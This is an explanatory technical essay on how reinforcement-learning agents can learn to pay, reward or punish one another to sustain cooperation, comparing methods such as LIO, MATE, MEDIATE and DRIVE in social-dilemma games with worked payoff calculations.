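Suppose two agents are playing Escape Room, and one of them, the giver, can see its partner's move and then send it a reward of 2, which is deducted from the giver's own reward. In one episode the partner happens to pull the lever. The door is open whether or not the giver pays, so the giver ends up with 10 if it doesn't pay and 8 if it does. Paying makes the partner more likely to pull the lever in future, but the benefit arrives in a later episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits it to whatever the giver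 did in that later episode.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that, to learn what to pay, such a giver would have to make a payment in one episode, change the partner's behaviour with it, and then happen to make the same payment again in the episode where the benefit appears. In Escape Room, they tested a central designer that could pay every agent and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. It succeeded in one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search they had used to tune its settings.

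### Gifts as ordinary actions

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) had already tried adding payment to the list of actions. It put ten agents in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few other apples are nearby. If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends. Agents could tag one another with a beam, which removed the target for 25 steps. They could also fire a second beam that split a reward of 1 equally among the agents it reached.

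The researchers compared three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost what the recipients gained. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent had 40 units per episode that it could only give away. Under the replenishable rule, each agent earned one such unit for every two apples it collected. With either budget, or with no gifts, the agents became greedy and stripped the orchard between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. They recovered only after learning to tag each other often enough to keep the number of active harvesters down. With zero-sum gifts, the agents' performance dipped only briefly and reached its best level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

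Most of this benefit didn't come from rewarding good behaviour. Early in training the agents took many random actions, including gifts, and under the zero-sum rule each gift reduced the giver's own reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents therefore learned to tag whoever stood in front of them, to avoid losing reward. They were already good at tagging by the time the orchard needed fewer harvesters.

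Gifts may also have encouraged restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and tested agents saved at different points in training, those from the zero-sum runs became greedy more slowly than the others. They still became greedy, though, and agents eventually stopped giving under all three rules. The budgeted agents still used the gift action occasionally, but only as a way of waiting once they had nothing left to give. Lupu and Precup attribute the decline to free-riding, since each agent does better by keeping its reward while others give. The delay between a gift and its effect would produce the same decline. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart or see what others had chosen to do, so they had little chance of learning to reward a particular action.

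*Gifting* worked better in games where agents need help only to start cooperating. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses it in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters get the most food by hunting together, but one who hunts alone suffers a severe penalty. Without gifts, agents often learn to forage instead. A gift during training reduces the partner's risk, which encourages it to try hunting. Once both agents hunt, neither gains by going back to foraging, so the gifts can stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a partner that no longer receives payment has a reason to defect again.

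### Learning through the recipient's update

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), by Yang and colleagues, removes payment from the list of actions. Each agent has an ordinary policy for playing the game and a separate *incentive function* for paying others. The agent trains its policy by policy gradient on all the reward it receives, including payments. It trains its incentive function by calculating how its payments changed what the recipients learned.

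The agents first play an episode. At each step, the giver's incentive function, a neural network with parameters $\eta$, takes in the giver's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment for each of those agents. Payments lie between zero and a fixed cap, so LIO can reward but can't penalise.

The recipient then updates its policy parameters $\theta$ with step size $b$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + b\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\, G_t(\eta)$$

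Here $o_t$ is the recipient's observation at step $t$, and $G_t$ is its return from that step onwards, including both environment reward and payments. The return depends on $\eta$, so the recipient's new policy does too. A slightly larger payment for pulling the lever would have produced a slightly different $\hat\theta$, and we can calculate the difference from the formula.

Next, the agents play a fresh episode with the updated policies. The giver measures its own environment return $J$ in this episode and applies the chain rule:

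$$\nabla_\eta J = (\nabla_\eta \hat\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta} J$$

The first factor is the effect of the payments on the recipient's new policy, which the giver computes by differentiating the update above. The second is the effect of that policy on the giver's return, which the giver estimates from the fresh episode as it would an ordinary policy gradient. If the payment has made the recipient more likely to pull the lever, and pulling the lever goes with high return for the giver, the product is positive, so the giver increases the payment.

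Finally, the giver subtracts a cost equal to a weight $\alpha$ times the discounted total it paid in the first episode. Yang and colleagues apply this cost only to the incentive function, because the policy doesn't decide what to pay.

A LIO agent measures the result of its partner's update after it happens, whereas a LOLA agent only predicts the update. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that reused the first episode instead of playing a new one, the giver earned a lower and more variable return and gave out more reward than it needed to.

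The giver must know the recipient's parameters and learning rule to differentiate through the recipient's update. But Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the giver estimates the parameters from the recipient's observed behaviour.

### One step in the prisoner's dilemma

The calculation is short enough to do by hand if the players don't remember earlier rounds. Let the recipient cooperate with probability $p$, and treat $p$ itself as the parameter it adjusts. With payments of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, the recipient's net gain from cooperating is again $\eta_C-\eta_D-1$, so one update gives

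$$\hat p = p + b(\eta_C-\eta_D-1)$$

The giver's payoff rises by 2 when the recipient cooperates. Raising $\eta_C$ by one unit raises $\hat p$ by $b$, and so is worth $2b$ to the giver in the next round. It also adds $p$ to the expected payment, since the giver pays $\eta_C$ only when the recipient cooperates. Each update to the incentive function therefore changes $\eta_C$ in proportion to

$$2b-\alpha p$$

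The payment grows only if $2b$ exceeds $\alpha p$. With $b = 0.1$, $p = 0.5$, and a payment of 1.5 for cooperating and none for defecting, the recipient's net gain is 0.5, so $p$ rises to 0.55 and the giver's expected payoff rises by 0.1. The incentive is working, but if $\alpha$ is 1, each extra unit of payment brings the giver 0.2 and costs 0.5, so the giver reduces the payment. Once the payment falls below 1, the recipient starts to cooperate less. The two updates balance only where the payment is 1 and $p$ equals $2b/\alpha$, which is 20% here and would be 0.2% if the step size $b$ were 0.001.

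This happens because LIO compares the whole cost of a payment with only part of its benefit. The recipient's change in behaviour may last for many episodes, but the giver counts the gain from just one. If the change lasted ten episodes, an extra unit of payment would be worth about 2 in this example, four times its cost. A small $\alpha$ crudely corrects for this. Yang and colleagues found that setting $\alpha$ too high drove payments to zero before either agent could learn their effect, while setting it to zero risked pointless payments. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well for them.

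Neural-network policies make the problem worse. Training usually adjusts a score that the network converts into a probability, so the recipient's update moves $p$ by an amount that contains the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$. This cuts the giver's benefit to a sixteenth at $p=0.5$ and to about a ten-thousandth at $p=0.01$. A recipient that has nearly stopped cooperating hardly responds to the giver's reward, because it so rarely takes the action that earns it. Yang and colleagues therefore make all their agents take some actions at random throughout training.

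They also prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the version without memory. Every update in the proof raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting by the same fixed amount, so the difference eventually passes 1 and stays above it. But the proof leaves out the cost term, and their prisoner's dilemma experiments set its weight to zero, so neither shows that the agents would still cooperate if they had to take into account what they paid.

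### What LIO achieved

In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 with two agents and 8 with three, over 20 runs. The agent that ended up at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost none for its other actions, while the agent that ended up at the door received almost none. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action, whether they chose from fixed amounts or a continuous range, sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. The same was true of LOLA agents with this action. All these agents could reward each other, so LIO's success is good evidence that the delay before a reward affects behaviour was the obstacle.

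Yang and colleagues also tried an asymmetric version in which only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner quickly reached a combined return near 9, whereas LOLA found this solution in 2 of 20 runs. Another method dealt with the delay by keeping the giver's behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes. It then evaluated that behaviour by the giver's average return in test episodes. This method improved steadily but more slowly than LIO, and it needed a recipient that learned fast.

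The recipient in this asymmetric game could have scored 0 by staying where it was, but even with payments it averaged between −1 and 0. Yang and colleagues explain that the giver didn't have to keep paying more than 1. Once early payments had made pulling the lever a habit, the recipient explored too little to go back to staying put, even when the payments no longer covered the cost of pulling it.

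Their Cleanup experiments used two agents on small maps, with five runs per method. One LIO agent came to specialise in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and gave it rewards. The pair collected far more than ordinary actor-critic learners, which cleaned a little and then competed for the apples. It also beat agents penalised for unequal rewards, and came close to the performance of a single central policy trained to control both agents for the joint reward.

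Yang and colleagues then tested whether the harvester had learned which actions to reward. During training, they paired it with scripted agents, including one that cleaned successfully and one that fired the cleaning beam but missed. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the harvester gave the successful cleaner much more reward. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. Its real partner had stopped missing by then, and the researchers suggest that without such examples the incentive function no longer distinguished misses from successful cleaning. The value influence signal fades for a similar reason, since both methods need the other agent's behaviour to vary.

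In the prisoner's dilemma, this time with memory of the previous round, two LIO agents reached a combined payoff near −2 per round, which corresponds to mutual cooperation. A LIO agent and an ordinary learner reached a combined payoff near −3, with the LIO agent defecting while rewarding its partner for cooperating. The partner has no incentive function, so it can't reward the LIO agent for cooperating, and the LIO agent's own policy learns naively and defects without such a reward.

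How unfair this is depends on the size of the payment. The LIO agent would be extorting its partner if it paid just over 1, because it would end up with about −1 and the partner with about −2, no better than under mutual defection. If it paid the maximum of 3, the partner would get 0 and the LIO agent −3. The LIO agent had no reason to keep its payments low, because the cost weight was zero in these runs. We can't tell from the combined payoff how the two shared it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method prevents an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

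Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) later retested LIO in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, running it 20 times per game, and got mixed results. LIO cooperated well in the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs but not with rescaled ones, and in Coins it cooperated less than several other methods.

### Looking further ahead

Yang and colleagues left open how a giver could account for effects beyond the recipient's next update, and how it could count its costs without losing the incentive too early. They also wanted a theory of learning in games whose rewards keep changing, and asked what should happen when recipients can refuse a payment.

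To look further ahead, they suggested keeping the incentive function fixed while the recipient makes several updates, then differentiating through all of them. The 2021 work on central designers gives a formula for this. Its method, MetaGrad, is a version of LIO in which one designer gives incentives to all the agents, aiming to increase their total reward. In all their experiments, though, Yang and colleagues let the agents make only one update before the designer changed its incentives. MetaGrad reached the best possible result in Escape Room with five agents, where two had to pull the lever, and with ten, where five had to.

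The drawback of looking only one update ahead appeared in a simulated economy where agents gather resources, trade and build houses, and the designer sets income-tax rates. The designer's reward was productivity multiplied by equality. In one run, the agents first learned to work without taxes. Once taxes were introduced, the designer soon taxed the most skilled agents so heavily that incomes were nearly equal after redistribution. Its reward peaked around episode 1,300 because productivity hadn't yet reacted. The skilled agents then worked less, and activity reached its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the designer changed its rates, but looking several updates ahead might have avoided the slump.

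An ordinary reinforcement-learning designer did much better in this economy than in Escape Room, although MetaGrad still beat it. The agents in the economy earn something at any tax rate, so the designer always gets some feedback. In Escape Room, a reward too small to offset the penalty for pulling the lever doesn't change the agents' behaviour, so the designer learns nothing from it.

### Changing payments slowly

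A designer can also let the recipients finish adapting before it changes the payments much. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system operator that adjusts payments more slowly than the players adjust their strategies. At each step, the operator moves each player's payment towards that player's *externality*, the effect of the player's action on everyone else.

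In the prisoner's dilemma, the externality of cooperating is 2, so the operator would pay 2 for it, which leaves the player better off by 1. To work this out, the operator only has to measure the effects of the current actions. It doesn't have to predict how the player learns, but it does have to wait for the player to learn.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if payments and strategies both stop changing, the outcome is socially optimal. They also give conditions under which the process settles, and show that two kinds of game can meet them, including one in which drivers choose routes and an operator sets tolls. The results assume that each set of payments leads to exactly one equilibrium and that the cost to society is strictly convex in the players' strategies, so it has a single lowest point. They apply to static games, where actions don't change a state that carries over to later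 steps. The prisoner's dilemma fails the convexity condition because its payoffs are linear, and Cleanup isn't static. The operator aims for the social optimum, whereas an LIO agent pays others to increase its own return.

### Planning for a best response

In economics, a principal who wants an agent to do costly work usually announces the payment first. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to games with many steps. At each step the principal offers a contract, which lists a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent sees the contract before it acts. An agent that has already learned what different contracts are worth to it can respond to a new offer at once, which removes the delay.

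Ivanov and colleagues' procedure alternates between finding the agent's best policy under the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given that policy. If the rules of a $T$-step game are fully known, it needs at most $T+1$ rounds to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards. When the rules are unknown, they use deep Q-learning for both sides. They trained a principal in a version of Coins where coins of an agent's own colour were worth five times as much to it as coins of the other colour. The principal was trained to maximise the players' combined welfare while paying as little as possible. A simpler hand-written payment scheme achieved much lower welfare for the same total payment. During training, however, the principal had access to the agents' own estimates of each action's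 value.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study one leader who pays several followers. Each follower has its own decision problem, and nothing it does affects the others, but the leader's reward depends on what they all do. If $x$ stands for the payments and $\theta$ for the followers' policies, the leader's problem is

$$\max_{x,\theta}\; V_l(\theta) - w\,C(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i\in\arg\max_{\theta'_i} V_i(\theta'_i;x_i)\ \text{ for every follower } i$$

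where $V_l$ is the leader's return, $C$ is the cost of the payments, $w$ is the weight on that cost, and $V_i$ is follower $i$'s return including payments. This is a *bilevel* problem, because the condition on each follower is itself an optimisation. LIO works on a problem of the same kind, but it follows the recipients through their updates instead of requiring them to have found their best policies.

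Wei and colleagues replace the inner optimisation with a single inequality, which says that the followers' total return must be at least the highest total they could get under the same payments:

$$\sum_i V_i(\theta_i;x_i)-\sum_i V_i^*(x_i)\ge 0$$

The left side can't be positive, so the inequality holds only when every follower is doing as well as it can. The algorithm changes payments and policies together, in small steps that raise the leader's objective while pushing the left side towards zero. It uses only first derivatives, so it needs much less computation than the usual approach of inverting a large matrix of second derivatives.

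Their theorem says that, for step size $\xi$, the algorithm's smallest distance from a stationary point over $K$ steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\xi}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{\xi K}}$$

Taking more steps shrinks the second term, but keeping the first small requires a small step size. The theorem assumes that followers are independent, that rewards and payments are bounded, that the cost of payments is smooth and bounded, and that the inequality's left side is differentiable at every step the algorithm takes.

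A stationary point is one where no small change brings an improvement, and it can be far from the best solution. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the leader can divert one follower from its own goal for a payment of 1 and another for 2. The leader gets 5 if it diverts one follower and 6 if it diverts both. Its best plan is to pay only the first follower, for a net gain of 4. Paying nothing is also a stationary point, because a small payment costs the leader something without changing either follower's behaviour. Paying only the second follower and paying both are stationary points too, each with a net gain of 3.

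The same difficulty appeared in their experiment, where two robots on a grid prefer a goal worth 10 and the leader wants them to visit lesser goals worth 8. All runs started with payments of 2 to each robot, but with different policies:

| Robots' starting policies | Final payments | Leader's return | Leader's return minus weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the robots | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
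| Best for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to visit the lesser goals, one unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The algorithm did well when the robots started out doing what the leader wanted, but it gained almost nothing when they started out pursuing their own interests, as independent agents presumably would.

The proof also seems to have a gap for softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities and are the usual kind in neural networks. It needs a follower's gradient to stay large enough relative to how far the follower is from its best return, with one constant that works for every policy. Wei and colleagues derive that constant from the gradient at the current policy. But a softmax policy that almost always takes a bad action has a gradient close to zero even though it is far from its best return, so no single constant can work. A recipient with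 such a policy has almost stopped exploring, and the small gradient is also why payment has little effect on it.

The analysis also assumes that a follower with several equally good policies picks the one the leader prefers, which is why a payment of exactly 1 is enough in the example. A learner that gains nothing by changing its policy has no reason to do so, so the leader would have to pay it slightly more. Wei and colleagues leave followers that break ties differently to future work.

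### Hidden rewards and the right to refuse

The leader in this analysis also knows each follower's rewards and how the follower's actions change its situation. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) drops the assumption that the leader knows the rewards. In its setting, a principal repeatedly pays a single agent that is still learning what its own actions are worth. The principal never sees the agent's rewards, so it estimates them from the agent's choices, sometimes trying out incentives at random to learn more. The paper bounds how much the principal loses by having to learn, without restricting the algorithm the agent uses. It leaves the case of several agents open.

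In all these methods, recipients have no say in the incentives they receive. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) lets one agent propose a rule for transferring reward between agents, based on the state and everyone's actions. The transfers must sum to zero, and the rule applies only if the other agents accept it. It then adjusts rewards automatically, so nobody can break it. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the recipient learned to pull the lever while the giver's rewards were high, and kept pulling after they fell below the penalty of 1 for doing so. A contract fixing the reward above 1 would have stopped the giver from lowering it later.

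## How large should a payment be, and can a simple rule set it?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment for cooperating must exceed the 1 that the recipient would gain by defecting. If the payment comes out of the giver's own reward, it must also be less than the 2 that the giver gains from the recipient's cooperation. Any payment between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both agents better off than if both defected.

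Multiplying every payoff by 5 leaves the dilemma the same but moves the useful range to between 5 and 10, so a payment of 1.5 no longer changes what a naive learner does. Altmann and colleagues point out that rewards can change like this when a sensor wears out, demand shifts or someone revises a specification. A giver that had settled on a payment would then have to find a new one.

The minimum payment for any prisoner's dilemma depends on four payoffs. An agent receives $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. In the standard game these are 0, −1, −2 and −3. Defecting gains an agent $T-R$ against a cooperator and $P-S$ against a defector. Both gains are 1 here, but in other versions of the game they can differ from each other.

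### Tokens of a fixed size

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, fix the size in advance. In their method, MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange), every incentive is a token of size $x$, normally 1. After each move, an agent checks whether its reward and new situation together are at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends a token in thanks to every agent within reach. Each recipient adds the token to its reward and makes the same check, then replies with $+x$ if the check passes and $-x$ if it fails.

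The agent then learns from the sum of its environment reward, the largest token it received and the lowest reply. Because the sum uses the lowest reply, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise the agent, even if all the others are content.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each receive a token and a favourable reply, so each gets $R+2x$. If one agent defects, it does well and sends a token. Its partner keeps the token but is still worse off than it expected, so it replies with $-x$. The defector ends up with $T-x$ and the cooperator with $S+x$. Two defectors stay at $P$. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if $R+2x \ge T-x$, and against a defector if $S+x \ge P$. Together, these conditions give the threshold that Altmann and colleagues state:

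$$x \ge \max\Big\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\Big\}$$

In the standard game this is the larger of 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. With all payoffs multiplied by 5, it is the larger of 5 and 5/3, so the token must be at least 5. The table shows what an agent receives in each case if the token stays at 1:

| Agent's move and partner's move | Standard payoffs | Payoffs multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
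| Both cooperate | 1 | −3 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | −1 | −1 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −2 | −14 |
| Both defect | −2 | −10 |

With the standard payoffs, cooperating yields 2 more than defecting against a cooperator and the same against a defector. With the larger payoffs, defecting yields more in both cases.

A token can also be too large. Phan and colleagues tried tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with 20 runs each. In Coins with four players, only a token of 1 worked well, and with any other size the group earned less than agents that moved at random. With small tokens, the agents still took other players' coins. With large tokens, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and then took the coins itself. With a token of 4, when another player takes a coin of an agent's colour, that agent loses 2 in the game but receives 4, so it gains 2 overall.

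A wider range of token values worked in Harvest with twelve agents, where 0.5, 1 and 2 all did well. A token of 0.25 was too small to compensate agents for harvesting less. With a token of 4, most agents stopped pursuing apples because they could earn more by standing near each other and exchanging tokens.

Large tokens are tempting partly because sending them doesn't reduce the sender's own reward. The two cooperators in the table receive 1 each, although the game itself gives each of them −1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that creating reward in this way fundamentally changes the game. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (2022) instead requires agents to pay for the incentives they give. Under specific assumptions, it derives conditions for two-way cooperation to be stable or to fail.

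### Letting the agents choose the token

*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) keeps MATE's exchange but lets each agent adjust its token, which starts at 0.1. After every epoch of ten episodes, the agent calculates the proportional change in its estimate of its own return. It multiplies this by the absolute value of the lowest reward it has received and adds a tenth of the result to its token.

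The agents then average their tokens, because unequal tokens can reduce cooperation. In two-player Coins, agents cooperated most when both used a token of 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other used 2, since the larger token gives its sender more influence. To keep its token private, each agent splits it into parts and sends these to different neighbours, which pass on only the totals of what they receive.

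After averaging, an agent can base its next adjustment on the shared token ("synchronised") or on its own previous one ("isolated"). The researchers tested both versions over eight runs. In Coins they measured the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, and in Harvest the group's total reward:

| Method | Two-player Coins, rewards scaled down | Six-player Coins | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
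| Naive learning | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| Adjusted tokens, no averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |

The first column is good evidence that a fixed token fails when rewards shrink and that agents can find a better one. Averaging matters most with six players, where agents that adjusted their tokens separately did little better than naive learners. The Harvest figures are much weaker evidence, because the best version beat naive learning by only 12, which is within the variation between runs.

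Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, also replace MATE's hand-set token with one that adapts.

These rules still base the token on something other than the gain from defecting. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves that gain unchanged but changes MEDIATE's estimated returns and lowest reward, so the token may change too. Altmann and colleagues note in the short version of their 2026 paper that such shifts can therefore require retuning.

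### Exchanging differences in reward

In that paper's method, DRIVE (dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange), agents exchange differences between their rewards instead of a token, so the incentive is always in the same units as the game's rewards.

An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current epoch and sends back the difference. With two agents, agent 2's reply to agent 1 is

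$$\Delta_{1,2} = \bar u_2 - u_1$$

where $\bar u_2$ is agent 2's average and $u_1$ is agent 1's current reward. Agent 1 adds this reply to its reward, and agent 2 subtracts it from its own. The same happens in the other direction if agent 2 has sent a request.

Suppose agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates, so they get 0 and −3, and suppose their averages equal these current rewards. Agent 1 has done well, so it sends 0. Agent 2 has done badly and sends no request of its own, but it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1's reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3, and agent 2's becomes −3 + 3 = 0. The exchange has swapped their payoffs. If both agents make the same move, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The agents therefore learn from this table:

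| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the partner does. If all payoffs are five times as large, the exchange turns 0 and −15 into −15 and 0, and cooperating is better by 10. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the differences between them. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, and still does after the payoffs are scaled or shifted in these ways.

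With two agents, DRIVE only moves reward from one to the other, whereas MATE creates it. In larger groups, DRIVE can also create reward, because an agent counts only the lowest reply it receives. A defector with two equally exploited neighbours therefore loses the difference once, while each neighbour gains the full amount.

The change in scale also has to be the same for all agents. Suppose two agents both cooperate, but one gets −1 and the other, whose payoffs are five times as large, gets −5. If both send requests, the exchange changes these rewards to −9 and 3, because DRIVE treats the agent with the smaller loss as if it were exploiting the other. Phan and colleagues raise a related problem with tokens. Agents that value the same events differently would have to convert tokens from one "currency" to another.

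The full swap also depends on the averages. They match the current rewards if one agent has been exploiting the other all along, but a single defection after long cooperation reduces the defector's reward much less. After 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, one defection lowers the partner's average only to −1.02, so the defector ends that round with −1.02 instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. It then loses about 0.03 in the next round and slightly less in each one after that, because its partner's average stays lower than its own. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one unlucky round wouldn't trigger a large transfer, but this also makes the swap weaker at deterring occasional defection. Their proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes settled behaviour.

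They also stress that better incentives don't guarantee that learning converges. An agent still has to try cooperating often enough to discover that doing so earns it more reward, while its partner's policy and average reward keep changing.

### Tests under changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO, MATE (using a token of 1) and inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than others. They used the prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve, and trained each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs.

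With constant rewards, DRIVE had little or no advantage over MATE. They tied for first in two-player Coins. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative with four players, and MATE was slightly more cooperative in Harvest.

The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

- **Linear growth:** rewards rose steadily to five times their original size.
- **Decay:** rewards shrank exponentially to about 2% of their original size.
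- **Steps:** rewards started at ten times their original size, and the factor rose by 1 every 1,000 epochs.
- **Damped wave:** rewards repeatedly shrank to almost nothing and recovered, reaching a lower peak each time.

DRIVE's results hardly changed under the first three. Under the wave, cooperation dipped around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, when the rewards were so close to zero that there was almost no dilemma to solve, but it soon recovered.

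MATE kept cooperating only in Harvest with linear growth. In every other case its cooperation fell considerably, sometimes below that of naive learners, and under the wave it did not recover from the dips. The size of the smallest adequate token helps explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma, it equals the factor by which the rewards have changed, so a token of 1 is too small almost from the start of linear growth and is never large enough under the steps. By the end of the decay, a token of 1 is more than 50 times as large as it needs to be.

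The threshold may also explain the exception. Altmann and colleagues measured payoffs per step in a two-player version of Harvest as roughly $T=0.9$, $R=0.3$, $P=0.06$ and $S=-0.01$, which gives a threshold of 0.2. Five times that threshold is 1, so MATE's token would stay just large enough throughout the linear growth but not under the steps. This agreement could be partly luck, since a token of 0.25 did badly with twelve agents even though it exceeds 0.2.

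LIO agents kept cooperating through every change in four-player Coins but cooperated much less in the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payments were capped at 3. By cooperating, the recipient gives up more than 3 after epoch 2,000 under linear growth, and 10 from the start under the step changes, so even the largest payment can't make up for the loss. Inequity aversion never did better than naive learning in Coins.

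All the methods in these tests rescaled their returns to a standard average and spread. This makes a naive learner immune to changes in scale, but the learner still defects. Rescaling doesn't help MATE either, because dividing the environment reward and the token by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

The comparison shows that DRIVE works without retuning where the older methods would need it. MEDIATE wasn't tested, so the comparison doesn't show whether DRIVE beats a token that adapts.

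### Agents that lie or refuse

DRIVE relies on a defector to send the message that leads to its own penalty. If the defector stays silent, it keeps its reward of 0 and its cooperating partner keeps −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent forfeits the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. This is doubtful for two players. Two cooperators exchange a difference of zero, so a silent agent gives up nothing, and it earns 0 by defecting against a cooperator instead of −1 by cooperating.

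Larger groups cope better with missing replies, because a defector that sends a request receives a penalty if it has harmed at least one honest neighbour. But Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

An agent can gain even more by lying than by staying silent. Suppose the defector gets 0 but reports −10. Its partner's average is −3, so the partner replies with +7, and the defector ends up with 7 and the partner with −10. The replying agent can also lie. If both agents cooperate and one replies with −5 when the true difference is zero, it ends up with 4 and the other with −6. In a group, the lowest reply counts, so the agent that exaggerates its losses most has the most effect. Altmann and colleagues recognise false replies as a weakness and suggest random audits as one remedy.

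MATE reveals less, because other agents learn from a token only that its sender is satisfied. Phan and colleagues tested it with one agent that broke the rules by sending no tokens, ignoring replies or leaving the exchange. In four-player Coins, the group earned less than when every agent followed the rules, but more than naive learners did. It cooperated least when the agent left the exchange. In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with others they can see, a single rule-breaker made no difference. These results are for the group as a whole and don't show whether the agent gained by breaking the rules, which its owner would want to know.

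Messages can also go missing by accident. Cooperation declined in four-player Coins when 10% of MATE's messages failed, but lasted in Harvest until more than 40% failed.

### Announcing the payment first

In all these exchanges, the incentive comes after the action, so it can change behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. A giver can avoid much of this delay by making its offer before the recipient acts.

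*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with two agents that took turns for 20 steps. On its turn, an agent could help the other, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the other's by 100. Two ordinary Q-learning agents trained for 5,000 episodes learned never to help, so both got 0. In the second version, each agent also started with one unit of money. Before each turn, the other agent could pay one unit to the agent about to act, which was then bound by contract to help. The agents learned to pay every time. Each helped on all ten of its turns and received help on the other ten, for a return of 990.

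The payer makes the payment and receives its reward of 100 in the same step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can connect the two without the separate calculation that LIO needs.

This success depended on the early offer, but also on the recipient having no choice once the payer had paid. If the recipient had been free to keep the money and do nothing, it would have avoided a cost of 1, and the payer would have had no immediate return to learn from. An offer that the recipient can decline works immediately only if the recipient already knows what the payment is worth to it, as in the contracts that Ivanov and colleagues studied.

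The contract also largely removes the problem of choosing how large a payment should be. Money in this experiment is separate from reward, so multiplying all the rewards by 5 wouldn't make one unit of money too small to secure help. The price matters only relative to how much money the agents hold. At a price of two units, neither agent could have made the first offer. Lu and colleagues set the price by hand and leave open how agents should price actions based on what has happened before.

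## When is it worth punishing another agent?

A giver can penalise defection instead of rewarding cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 1 for defecting works on a naive learner just as a reward above 1 for cooperating does. But once the recipient mostly cooperates, the giver loses less by using penalties. Suppose the giver loses 1.5 of its own reward each time it delivers a reward or penalty of 1.5, and the recipient has come to cooperate 95% of the time. The giver then loses an average of 1.425 per round if it rewards cooperation, but only 0.075 if it punishes defection, because defection is rare.

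Penalties use up a lot of the punisher's own reward at the start, though, while the recipient still defects in most rounds. As with giving rewards, the punisher benefits only after the recipient has learned.

Larger groups add another obstacle, because each agent would do best if another agent did the punishing. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. For example, the public goods game might have five agents, an endowment of 1, a factor of 3, and a penalty of 0.7 that also reduces the punisher's reward by 0.7. If the penalty persuades a free-rider to contribute, every other agent gains 0.6 per round, including the three who didn't punish. Contributing reduces an agent's own reward by only 0.4, which is less than the penalty, so one punisher is enough to deter the other four. But if every agent leaves the punishing to others, nobody punishes and the original dilemma returns.

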